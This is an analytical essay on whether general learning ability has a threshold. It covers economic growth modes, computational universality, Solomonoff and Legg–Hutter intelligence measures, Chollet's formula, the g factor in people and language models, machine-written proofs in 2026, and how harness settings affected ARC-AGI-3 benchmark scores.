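His timing estimates did worse. The three-term model put the next transition in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial mode lasted for as much growth as foraging or farming did. Both dates had passed when he revised the paper. Other ways of measuring the length of a mode gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

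Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-term model forecast 35-fold economic growth by 2000, and the three-term model forecast 22-fold. The economy actually grew 37-fold. This is useful evidence, but industry was well under way by 1900, so the check doesn't test whether the method can predict a new mode.

More recent figures count against the three-term model. In that model, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, when the formula implies a doubling time of about twelve and a half years. But Open Philanthropy reports that world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

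Economic growth may not have had separate modes. Open Philanthropy describes a history in which the economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. A single equation can produce this kind of growth without any transitions. Cannell himself considers one such model, by David Roodman, the best available guide to the near future, and it predicts infinite growth around 2047. So someone can believe that there was only one transition and still expect explosive growth. Hanson's modes fit his data better than a simple curve of this type, with an average error of under 2% compared with 10%, but they also have more adjustable parameters.

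The data are too poor to decide the matter. Only two population estimates cover the time before 10,000 BC, and the doubling time for foraging depends heavily on them. A contributor to the discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that almost nobody in this literature, including Hanson, systematically measures how well the models fit the data. The growth modes show that huge accelerations have happened since culture began, which counts against the view that nothing important could follow it. But they give very little reason to expect another at any particular speed or date.

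### One more contributor

Some people who credit culture with human success think the symmetry argument leaves out the world AI will enter. The first humans to accumulate knowledge had no civilisation to join, so even a slight ability to do it set them apart from every other animal. An AI system slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would enter an economy where people already do this on an enormous scale. Like a brilliant professor, or a worker whom employers could easily copy, it would speed up human progress rather than build a rival civilisation.

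This does break the symmetry, at least at the start. It is a good argument against a single system overtaking the world in a few days, but a weaker one against a new regime that takes years to arrive. Suppose that AI firms make up a thousandth of the economy and double in size every year, while everything else doubles every 15 years. AI firms would remain a small part of the economy for most of a decade, then pass half of it during the eleventh year.

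Hanson observes that many parts of an economy grow much faster than the whole for a while, and that nearly all slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them. AI firms would slow down too if they still needed people to run their experiments, build their factories or check their results.

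## Whether a universal learner leaves any room above it

Several people in this debate compare the human mind to a universal computer. Cannell uses the comparison to argue that no comparable transition can follow culture, and Hassabis to argue that the brain is general. If the comparison holds, an advanced AI system might learn much faster than people but still be unable to learn anything they couldn't. Whether this follows depends on what universality guarantees.

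### What one machine can do with enough time

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines what it writes and which way it moves. With one table it adds numbers, and with another it sorts a list. Because a table is itself a string of symbols, it can also be written on the tape. Turing designed a single machine that reads any other machine's table and does what that machine would do. Ordinary computers work on the same principle as this universal Turing machine, with programs in place of tables.

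Nobody has found a realistic computer that can compute anything a universal Turing machine can't. Quantum computers should be much faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer could eventually finish them too. Some questions are beyond every computer, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Apart from its limited memory, a cheap laptop can therefore compute anything that any known, realistic computer can.

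This changes when programs have a time limit. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Suppose the limit is n² steps for an input of n symbols. A program D could take the text of another program as input, run that program on that same text for up to n² steps, and then give the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within n² steps can agree with D on every input, because it would disagree with D about its own text. D needs somewhat more than n² steps, since running another program involves some overhead, but n³ steps are enough for long texts. (A programmer can make a short program long enough by adding comments.) So computers can solve some problem in n³ steps that they can't solve in n². The same argument works for n³ and n⁴, and so on without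 end.

The theorem is about how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so a computer does not reach a higher level just by being a million times faster. But a speedup that large can decide whether a system is useful. If one system finishes a task in a day and another needs a million days, or about 2,700 years, both can do the task in principle, but only the faster one can finish in time for someone who needs the answer.

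Even a millionfold increase in speed helps much more with some problems than with others:

| Steps for a problem of size n | Largest problem solvable in the same time |
|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 times larger |
| n² | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 20 items larger |

Checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, so someone who could handle 40 choices could handle only 60 after becoming about a million times faster. A method that took n² steps would handle 60 choices in 3,600 steps instead of more than a billion billion. Better methods can therefore matter far more than speed, and being a universal learner doesn't determine how good a system is at finding them.

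### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch applies universality to minds. He argues that systems tend to become universal in a jump, when a small change made for a limited purpose gives them a much wider reach than their makers intended. Charles Babbage, for example, set out in the 1820s to build a machine that would print mathematical tables without errors, and later designed one that would have been a universal computer.

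Deutsch thinks that human thought made a similar jump, and that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. He concludes that a better mind could differ from a human one only in speed and memory. An alien's thinking, for example, would be a physical process, so a universal computer could simulate it, and people can build such computers and use them to extend their own memory and speed. If the alien could still grasp an explanation that no human ever could, its advantage would have to come from something that no program could reproduce, and Deutsch regards belief in such a thing as belief in the supernatural.

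He also suggests that this ability evolved because people needed creativity just to copy one another. A child can't see the idea behind an adult's behaviour and has to guess it. Most societies then used that creativity to keep their traditions unchanged, until the Enlightenment encouraged people to criticise and improve ideas. Deutsch, like Ruthenis, therefore expects a long delay between the jump and its visible effects.

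The problem with Deutsch's argument is that a laptop is also a universal computer, yet it can't explain anything without the right software. Universality guarantees that some program would make the laptop do a given task, but not that the laptop has that program or could find it. If its only program is a calculator, it will never produce a theory of gravity, however long it runs. Deutsch accepts this, and thinks that human brains run a special program that nobody yet knows how to write and that other animals lack. But then he needs the program to be universal, and a theorem about computers can't establish that. Someone would have to show that this particular program can produce every explanation.

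Deutsch's alien example also equates running a program with understanding it. With enough pencils and paper, a patient person could carry out every step of the alien's thinking by hand without knowing what it was about, just as a child can do long division without knowing why it works. To understand something complicated, people have to group its details into a few ideas they can hold in mind together. Deutsch's argument requires that the details of every explanation can be grouped this way. That may be true, since students now learn in a week what took mathematicians centuries to work out, but nobody has proved it.

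Even if Deutsch is right, two populations of universal explainers could follow different growth equations, for example if only one could copy its experts. Universality therefore gives little support to Cannell's claim that the cultural transition can happen only once.

### Truths that may be closed to people

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that humans will never be able to understand some truths. He calls a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. A monkey, for example, will never understand electrons, however long it thinks about them. McGinn sees no reason why humans should be the only species without such limits.

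McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know about experience through introspection and about neurons through the senses, and neither source reveals both. He infers that people can't form a concept of whatever connects the two, though he thinks the connection is natural and might be obvious to a different kind of mind.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys don't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This is a real difference, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee understanding its answer. A ten-year-old can understand what Fermat's Last Theorem claims, while few professional mathematicians have followed the whole proof. McGinn's evidence isn't strong either, because a problem people will never solve looks just like one they haven't solved yet.

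Others think human intelligence is a ceiling for biological reasons. Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that once language allowed people to cooperate in very large groups, culture determined their behaviour and natural selection stopped favouring greater intelligence. He concludes that no species anywhere will evolve to be smarter than humans. This is doubtful, because selection continues for as long as intelligence affects how many children people have. Even if evolution has this limit, engineers might still be able to build something smarter.

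### An ideal learner that nobody can build

Mathematicians have also asked what the best possible learner would be. Their answer uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how far a computer program can compress a piece of data:

K(x) = length of the shortest program that prints x

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The exact complexity depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them.

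No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program of, say, 10,000 bits that searched for a string with a complexity above a million bits and printed the first one it found. But by definition, no program under a million bits can print such a string.

In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to describe an ideal way of predicting data. His learner considers every program whose output matches the data so far and gives each program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The learner predicts whatever the programs with the most combined weight predict.

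Suppose a program of K bits produces the data, a series of yes-or-no answers with no randomness. The programs start with a total weight of at most 1 (given a suitable way of writing them), and the true program has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining weight belonged to programs that were wrong, and it drops them. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2⁻ᵐ. But the true program is never wrong, so at least 2⁻ᴷ always remains, and m can't exceed K. If the true program has 1,000 bits, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if it predicts forever.

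Solomonoff's learner makes at most K mistakes, so no other learner can beat it by more than K. In this sense there is a highest level of learning from data. But no machine can reach it, because the machine would have to determine which programs will run forever without producing another digit.

There is no highest level among learners that a computer can run. For any such learner, we can construct a binary sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the learner predicts. That learner is always wrong, but a program can generate the sequence, so a second learner with that program built in would always be right. Shane Legg showed in 2006 that a learner able to master every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex. This kind of learning therefore has no equivalent of the universal computer that people can build.

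So a more capable learner is always possible, but some of the extra capability may be useless. Nature probably doesn't produce sequences designed to defeat a particular learner, just as it doesn't produce all the patternless problems that the no-free-lunch theorem counts.

Solomonoff's result also leaves efficiency open. One could approximate his learner by trying every program of up to 100 bits, but there are more than 10³⁰ of them. A computer that tested a billion billion programs per second would take about 80,000 years, and each additional bit would double the time. Practical learners depend on shortcuts, and the theorem doesn't show which shortcuts are better. It also assumes that the learner doesn't choose its data. Choosing good yes-or-no questions can identify a number between one and a million in 20 questions, compared with an average of about half a million when trying one number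 after another.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

If a machine can learn things that people can't, its discoveries should be impossible to teach. Chess is a good place to test this, because AlphaZero learned it without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts that humans lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

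They treated a concept as a direction in the space of numbers AlphaZero uses to represent positions. To find one, they looked for a direction that separated the moves AlphaZero planned from worse sequences it had considered. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't yet know it and could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them too well.

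In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop with a natural move. AlphaZero moved the bishop further up the board, which lured a pawn forward, and in the main line it later gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually avoid such a trade, and this one would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

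| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

This suggests that experts can learn some of a machine's ideas from a few examples. But the study had no comparison group that tried both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions. The second set may have been easier, or seeing the solutions may simply have made the grandmasters more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept.

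The study is also weaker support for Deutsch than it seems, because it selected for ideas that are easy to teach. It can show that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is within human reach, but not that all of it is. And the grandmasters may have learned to recognise a type of move without being able to explain it. Schut and colleagues say that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

### Following machine-written proofs

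Mathematics is a better test of explanation, because a good proof usually shows why something is true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

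About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *On mass-produced math*, published four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Even if they match perfectly, that shows only that a result is correct, not that anyone understands it. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) compares understanding a proof to understanding software. The comparison fits, because people often use a program for years without knowing how it works.

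Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of them concerned the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help because its citations were often irrelevant and its key claims were scattered. When she asked for one of those claims, an AI system called Astra pieced it together from different parts of the paper. She called the central construction "alien craziness", but suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

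Other readers had similar trouble. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it in the bin. But these complaints are mostly about bad writing, and a badly written paper can contain an idea that people would easily understand if someone explained it well.

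By late November, at least one important result may still not have been understood. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it (72news.ru, citing the *FT*, 2026).

Experts have also accepted a result without fully understanding the argument. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists approved the proof after checking that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. In the blog post *The Shepherds Release the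 Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputes supporters' claim that the proof solves half of the official prize problem, and he sees few new ideas in it.

The written version may not match the proof that the computer checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A reader could then understand the whole paper and still not know why the verified proof works.

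People have done better with a machine-written proof when they organised the effort. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that after an OpenAI model solved the unit-distance problem in May, independent mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper. The mathematician Will Sawin then found a specific value for an exponent that the original proof had left open, which would have been hard to do without understanding the argument.

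The machines also rely heavily on human ideas. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) reports that the number theorist Ana Caraiani called it largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint quotes the physicist Edward Witten as saying that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the AI supplied more work of a kind that people can already do, as Deutsch would expect.

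Less than two months is too short to tell whether any of these proofs is beyond human understanding. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians didn't publish complete accounts of it until 2006. McGinn's view would gain much more support if specialists still couldn't explain one of the new proofs after several years of trying, with AI systems as tutors, while those systems used its ideas to prove further theorems.

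## Whether general learning can be measured apart from specific abilities

A correct proof shows what a system can do but not how well it learns. A student who solves an equation may have just worked out the method or may have memorised it last year. If general learning ability is more than a large stock of specific abilities, researchers should be able to measure the two separately.

Most intelligence tests don't measure general learning separately from specific abilities. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that standard IQ tests are static, meaning they ask one-off questions about what a person already knows and can do. A fast learner with little schooling may score badly. A dynamic test sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt, and records how the person adapts. Psychologists rarely use dynamic tests because they take a lot of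 the tester's time and give the tester more chances to bias the result. But when the learner is a machine, a computer can do the tester's job.

### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent chooses actions, and its environment responds with observations and with a number called the reward. The agent's universal intelligence is

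Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

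Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent should favour simple explanations. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test.

The weights heavily favour environments with short descriptions. Suppose that describing chess takes 500 bits, while describing a game in which one of two buttons always gives a reward takes 10. The button game then counts 2⁴⁹⁰ times as much as chess, or more than 10¹⁴⁷ times. Deep Blue would be almost perfect at chess but useless at nearly everything else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and usually repeats whatever has brought the best rewards. They don't know where people would rank, because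 much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn it into a practical test by running agents in environments generated by short random programs. But K depends on the choice of programming language, and a ten-bit difference in K changes an environment's weight in the score about a thousandfold. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, with a suitably chosen language, any computable agent can score close to the maximum.

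Some critics also reject weighting environments by simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects this weighting. The objection seems fair, because the environments people care about may not be simple.

A more serious problem for measuring general learning is that universal intelligence mixes what a system can learn with what it knew from the start. V counts the reward an agent collects, regardless of how the agent became able to collect it. An agent designed with the right habits therefore collects at least as much as one that had to discover them, and often more, because it doesn't need to explore.

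### Skill for a given amount of practice

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, tries to separate the two. He regards skill as a product of intelligence rather than a measure of it, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His formula divides by both:

I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

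The average covers a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as success, and ω is how much we value reaching it. C is a course of practice that brings the system to that level, p(C) is its probability, and the sum covers all such courses.

The other three quantities are measured against the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. P, for priors, is the fraction of that program the system already has when it starts. E, for experience, is the relevant new information practice provides. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the fraction the system has to supply itself, because neither its starting knowledge nor the simplest solution to the practice problems contains it.

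Suppose the shortest winning strategy for a new card game is 100 bits long, and each practice game offers 10 bits that the player still lacks. A fast learner starts with 20 bits and absorbs all 10 in each game, so it has 80 bits after six games and works out the last 20 itself. A slow learner also starts with 20 bits but absorbs only one per game, so it needs 60 games to reach 80. The nine bits it misses in each game are offered again in the next, and they count as experience each time.

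The table below gives the scores with ω and θ set to 1 and one course of practice for each system. It also includes a learner that starts with half the strategy and a program that starts with all of it.

| System | P | Practice games | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 60 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Prepared learner | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
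| Finished program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner, the fast learner, the prepared learner and the finished program all end up playing equally well, so a test of skill couldn't distinguish them. On the measure of learning ability, the finished program scores zero because it learned nothing, and the slow learner scores about an eighth as much as the fast one. The prepared learner needs half as many games as the fast learner but scores the same, because it started with more of the answer.

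"On the Measure of Intelligence" (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. This is much closer to what people mean by general learning ability than skill at any particular task is. But the paper's formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and prior knowledge is especially hard to estimate for a language model. If a model quickly learns a new card game, its training data may have included thousands of similar ones, so its speed may reflect what it already knew more than its ability to learn.

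The score also depends on the range of tasks it covers. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Chollet regards human intelligence as specialised, and he treats generality as a matter of degree within some range of tasks. Ruthenis believes that a system becomes general at a certain point. Chollet's account has no such point, although a system's score over human tasks could still rise suddenly.

If culture was the real transition, as Cannell argues, Chollet's measure would probably miss most of it, because the formula measures how well a learner uses information, and culture mainly changes how much useful information the learner receives. Suppose two equally good learners grow up in different societies, only one of which has schools. The learner who goes to school will know far more, but most of that difference counts as experience, which goes into the formula's denominator.

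### A list of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. The paper bases its test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

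Hendrycks and colleagues measure ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they leave out six physical or sensory domains, including smell, touch and movement, from an earlier list. They gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 57%.

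*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that this approach prevents a developer from claiming success by choosing only the abilities its model is good at, because psychologists drew up the categories before anyone tested an AI system on them. But the paper also points out that the definition requires a system to cover many domains, not to transfer what it knows to new conditions.

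Most of the ten abilities concern what a system can do now. Only two, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term storage, directly concern coping with something new or keeping what one has learned. A system that was perfect at the other eight and incapable of these two would score 80%, although it could hardly learn anything.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for a similar reason. A model that scores 90% for speed and nothing for long-term storage gains nine points towards AGI, even though it forgets everything between sessions. He says many models are in this position and compensate with long inputs or outside records. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise argues that an average lets excellence in one area hide a complete absence of ability in another.

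An alternative is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. If a system scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, its average is 81%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product, is zero. This would stop a system without long-term memory from scoring well, but it would also give zero to a deaf mathematician, who can learn a great deal. Any fair rule would have to treat some abilities as more essential to learning than others, which would require a theory of how learning works.

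### Why correlated abilities don't prove a common mechanism

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the g factor in the early twentieth century, after noticing that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Some psychologists now define intelligence as g. But the correlations show only that the scores go together, and several mechanisms could cause this.

Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in 1916 that no general ability is necessary. Suppose that the mind has 100 small abilities that vary independently of one another, and that each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will have a correlation of about

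25 / 50 = 0.5

With ten tests like this, a single statistical factor accounts for 55% of the differences in scores, even though the mind in this example has no general ability, only small ones that many tests happen to require.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more explanations, which improves the child's reasoning, which in turn makes it easier to guess what new words mean. In a very simplified version with two abilities, their final levels are

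x = a + cy
y = b + cx

The levels the two abilities would reach alone are a and b, which vary independently between people and with equal variance. The constant c is how much each ability helps the other. The correlation between x and y is then 2c / (1 + c²). At c = 0.25 it is 0.47, almost the same as in Thomson's example, even though a and b are uncorrelated.

Mutualism can also produce a threshold. If five abilities all start from the same level and each helps the other four, every one of them ends up at

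a / (1 − 4c)

At c = 0.2, each ability reaches five times the level it would have reached alone. At c = 0.24 it reaches 25 times that level, and at c = 0.25 it has no upper limit in the model. Real abilities would eventually run into other limits, but a slight increase in how much they help one another could still raise them greatly. A species might therefore become far more capable quite suddenly without acquiring anything like the single algorithm Ruthenis has in mind.

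Even if g did come from a single mechanism, that mechanism might not be what separates people from other species, because g reflects only differences between people. If every human brain has a learning mechanism that chimpanzees lack, it contributes nothing to differences in IQ, and someone who studied only those differences might wrongly conclude that the mechanism doesn't matter.

Intelligence tests also include only tasks that people can do. Chollet compares g to physical fitness. People who are good at running also tend to be good at swimming and climbing, so a statistician could extract a general fitness factor from tests of these abilities. That factor wouldn't show that the human body can cope with any environment, since even the fittest person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus.

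### Common factors in language models

Researchers have also looked for something like g in language models. In a 2023 preprint, David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the differences in performance. In a later version, published in 2024, he and Gilles Gignac used 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They again found a general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflected intelligence or just achievement.

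These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a broadly similar pattern. The largest component in its collection of test results was general capability. The next largest distinguished models that were good at long tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from other models. This profile is typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

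A common factor is even harder to interpret in language models than in people. Suppose each model handled arithmetic, French and law in separate modules that shared nothing. A company with a larger budget would train a larger model on more of all three, so its model would do better in every subject. Scores in the three subjects would then be strongly correlated across companies, even though the models had no general mechanism.

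Ilić's 2023 figures don't rule this out. The correlation between a model's size and its score on the general factor was 0.49, so size accounted for about a quarter of the variation (0.49² = 0.24). But size is only part of training scale, and the amount and quality of the data may explain much of the rest. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of others, so the study's 1,232 models provide much less evidence than 1,232 people would.

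A better test would compare models trained with equal computation and data, after giving each the same small amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks. If a model's score on the common factor still predicted how quickly it improved, that factor would be related to learning. Otherwise, "general capability" may only reflect how much a company spent on training.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026, puts less weight on a single factor. It covers 15 language models and 63 tasks, and describes each question by how much of each ability it requires. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on the method, explains that a language model rates every question from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. The original study uses 18 of these scales. If a model correctly answers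 nearly all questions that need level-2 logical reasoning but hardly any that need level 4, its logical reasoning level is about 3.

Unlike a g score, this level doesn't depend on which other models took the tests. The method can also predict whether a model will answer a particular new question correctly, even one from an unfamiliar benchmark. A general factor can't do this alone, because two models with the same overall score may fail at different things. But the profile only describes what a model can do when tested, so a model that reached level 3 after reading a million textbooks would look the same as one that reached it after reading a hundred.

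### Learning a game without instructions

Chollet designed the first version of ARC in 2019 to test how well a system copes with new problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "move every object down until it hits something", and the solver has to apply that rule to another grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising answers shouldn't help.

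But developers can still prepare for this type of puzzle. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model, trained only on ARC data, that solved about three quarters of the first version's public test puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The model can only do ARC puzzles, so a high score on a test of general learning doesn't prove that a system is a general learner. It scored only about 17% on the second version.

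The third version, released in March 2026, is interactive. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of unfamiliar environments that work like simple video games without instructions. Players must find out what their actions do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, which assume only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and have shapes.

Scores depend on how many actions a system takes compared with people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that runs the test, treats this as a measure of learning efficiency. In Chollet's terms, each action is a small piece of experience, so a good learner should need fewer actions. Before the launch, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

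No leading model scored above about 0.5% in March. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model retains.

In July, OpenAI had complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games,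 up from 13.3%, while writing about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize had not made public:

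| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the last row. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off and OpenAI's memory features on than with maximum reasoning under the Standard harness. For this test, remembering earlier play seems to matter more than thinking longer before each move.

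The Provider Adapter score is probably the better estimate of what the complete system can learn, because memory is part of learning. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also learn very slowly, and that wouldn't be a fair measure of how well people learn. OpenAI uses the same memory features in its ordinary products, so they weren't made for these games. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, and that only a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies. This is a good reason to use the Standard harness for rankings.

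The harness doesn't explain all of the progress, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% under the same Standard harness. Some news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and so credited the model with gains that came partly from the harness.

A harness can also supply knowledge. *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, a blog post by the software company Agno, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96% on the public games with Agno's own setup. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored about the same in one run, but it started with material from GPT-5.6, so it clearly shouldn't be credited with learning the games by itself. Both results are much weaker evidence than ARC Prize's because these games are public.

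Astra's action count may matter more than its score. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, a pattern the foundation calls more binary-like. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved. The pattern is a threshold within a single game, which a learner might cross in one game and miss in the next, so it isn't evidence that general learning ability itself has a threshold.

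Astra seems to learn the games in a fairly general way. It wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting their patrols. A system that relied on ready-made solutions would not need to write such notes or programs.

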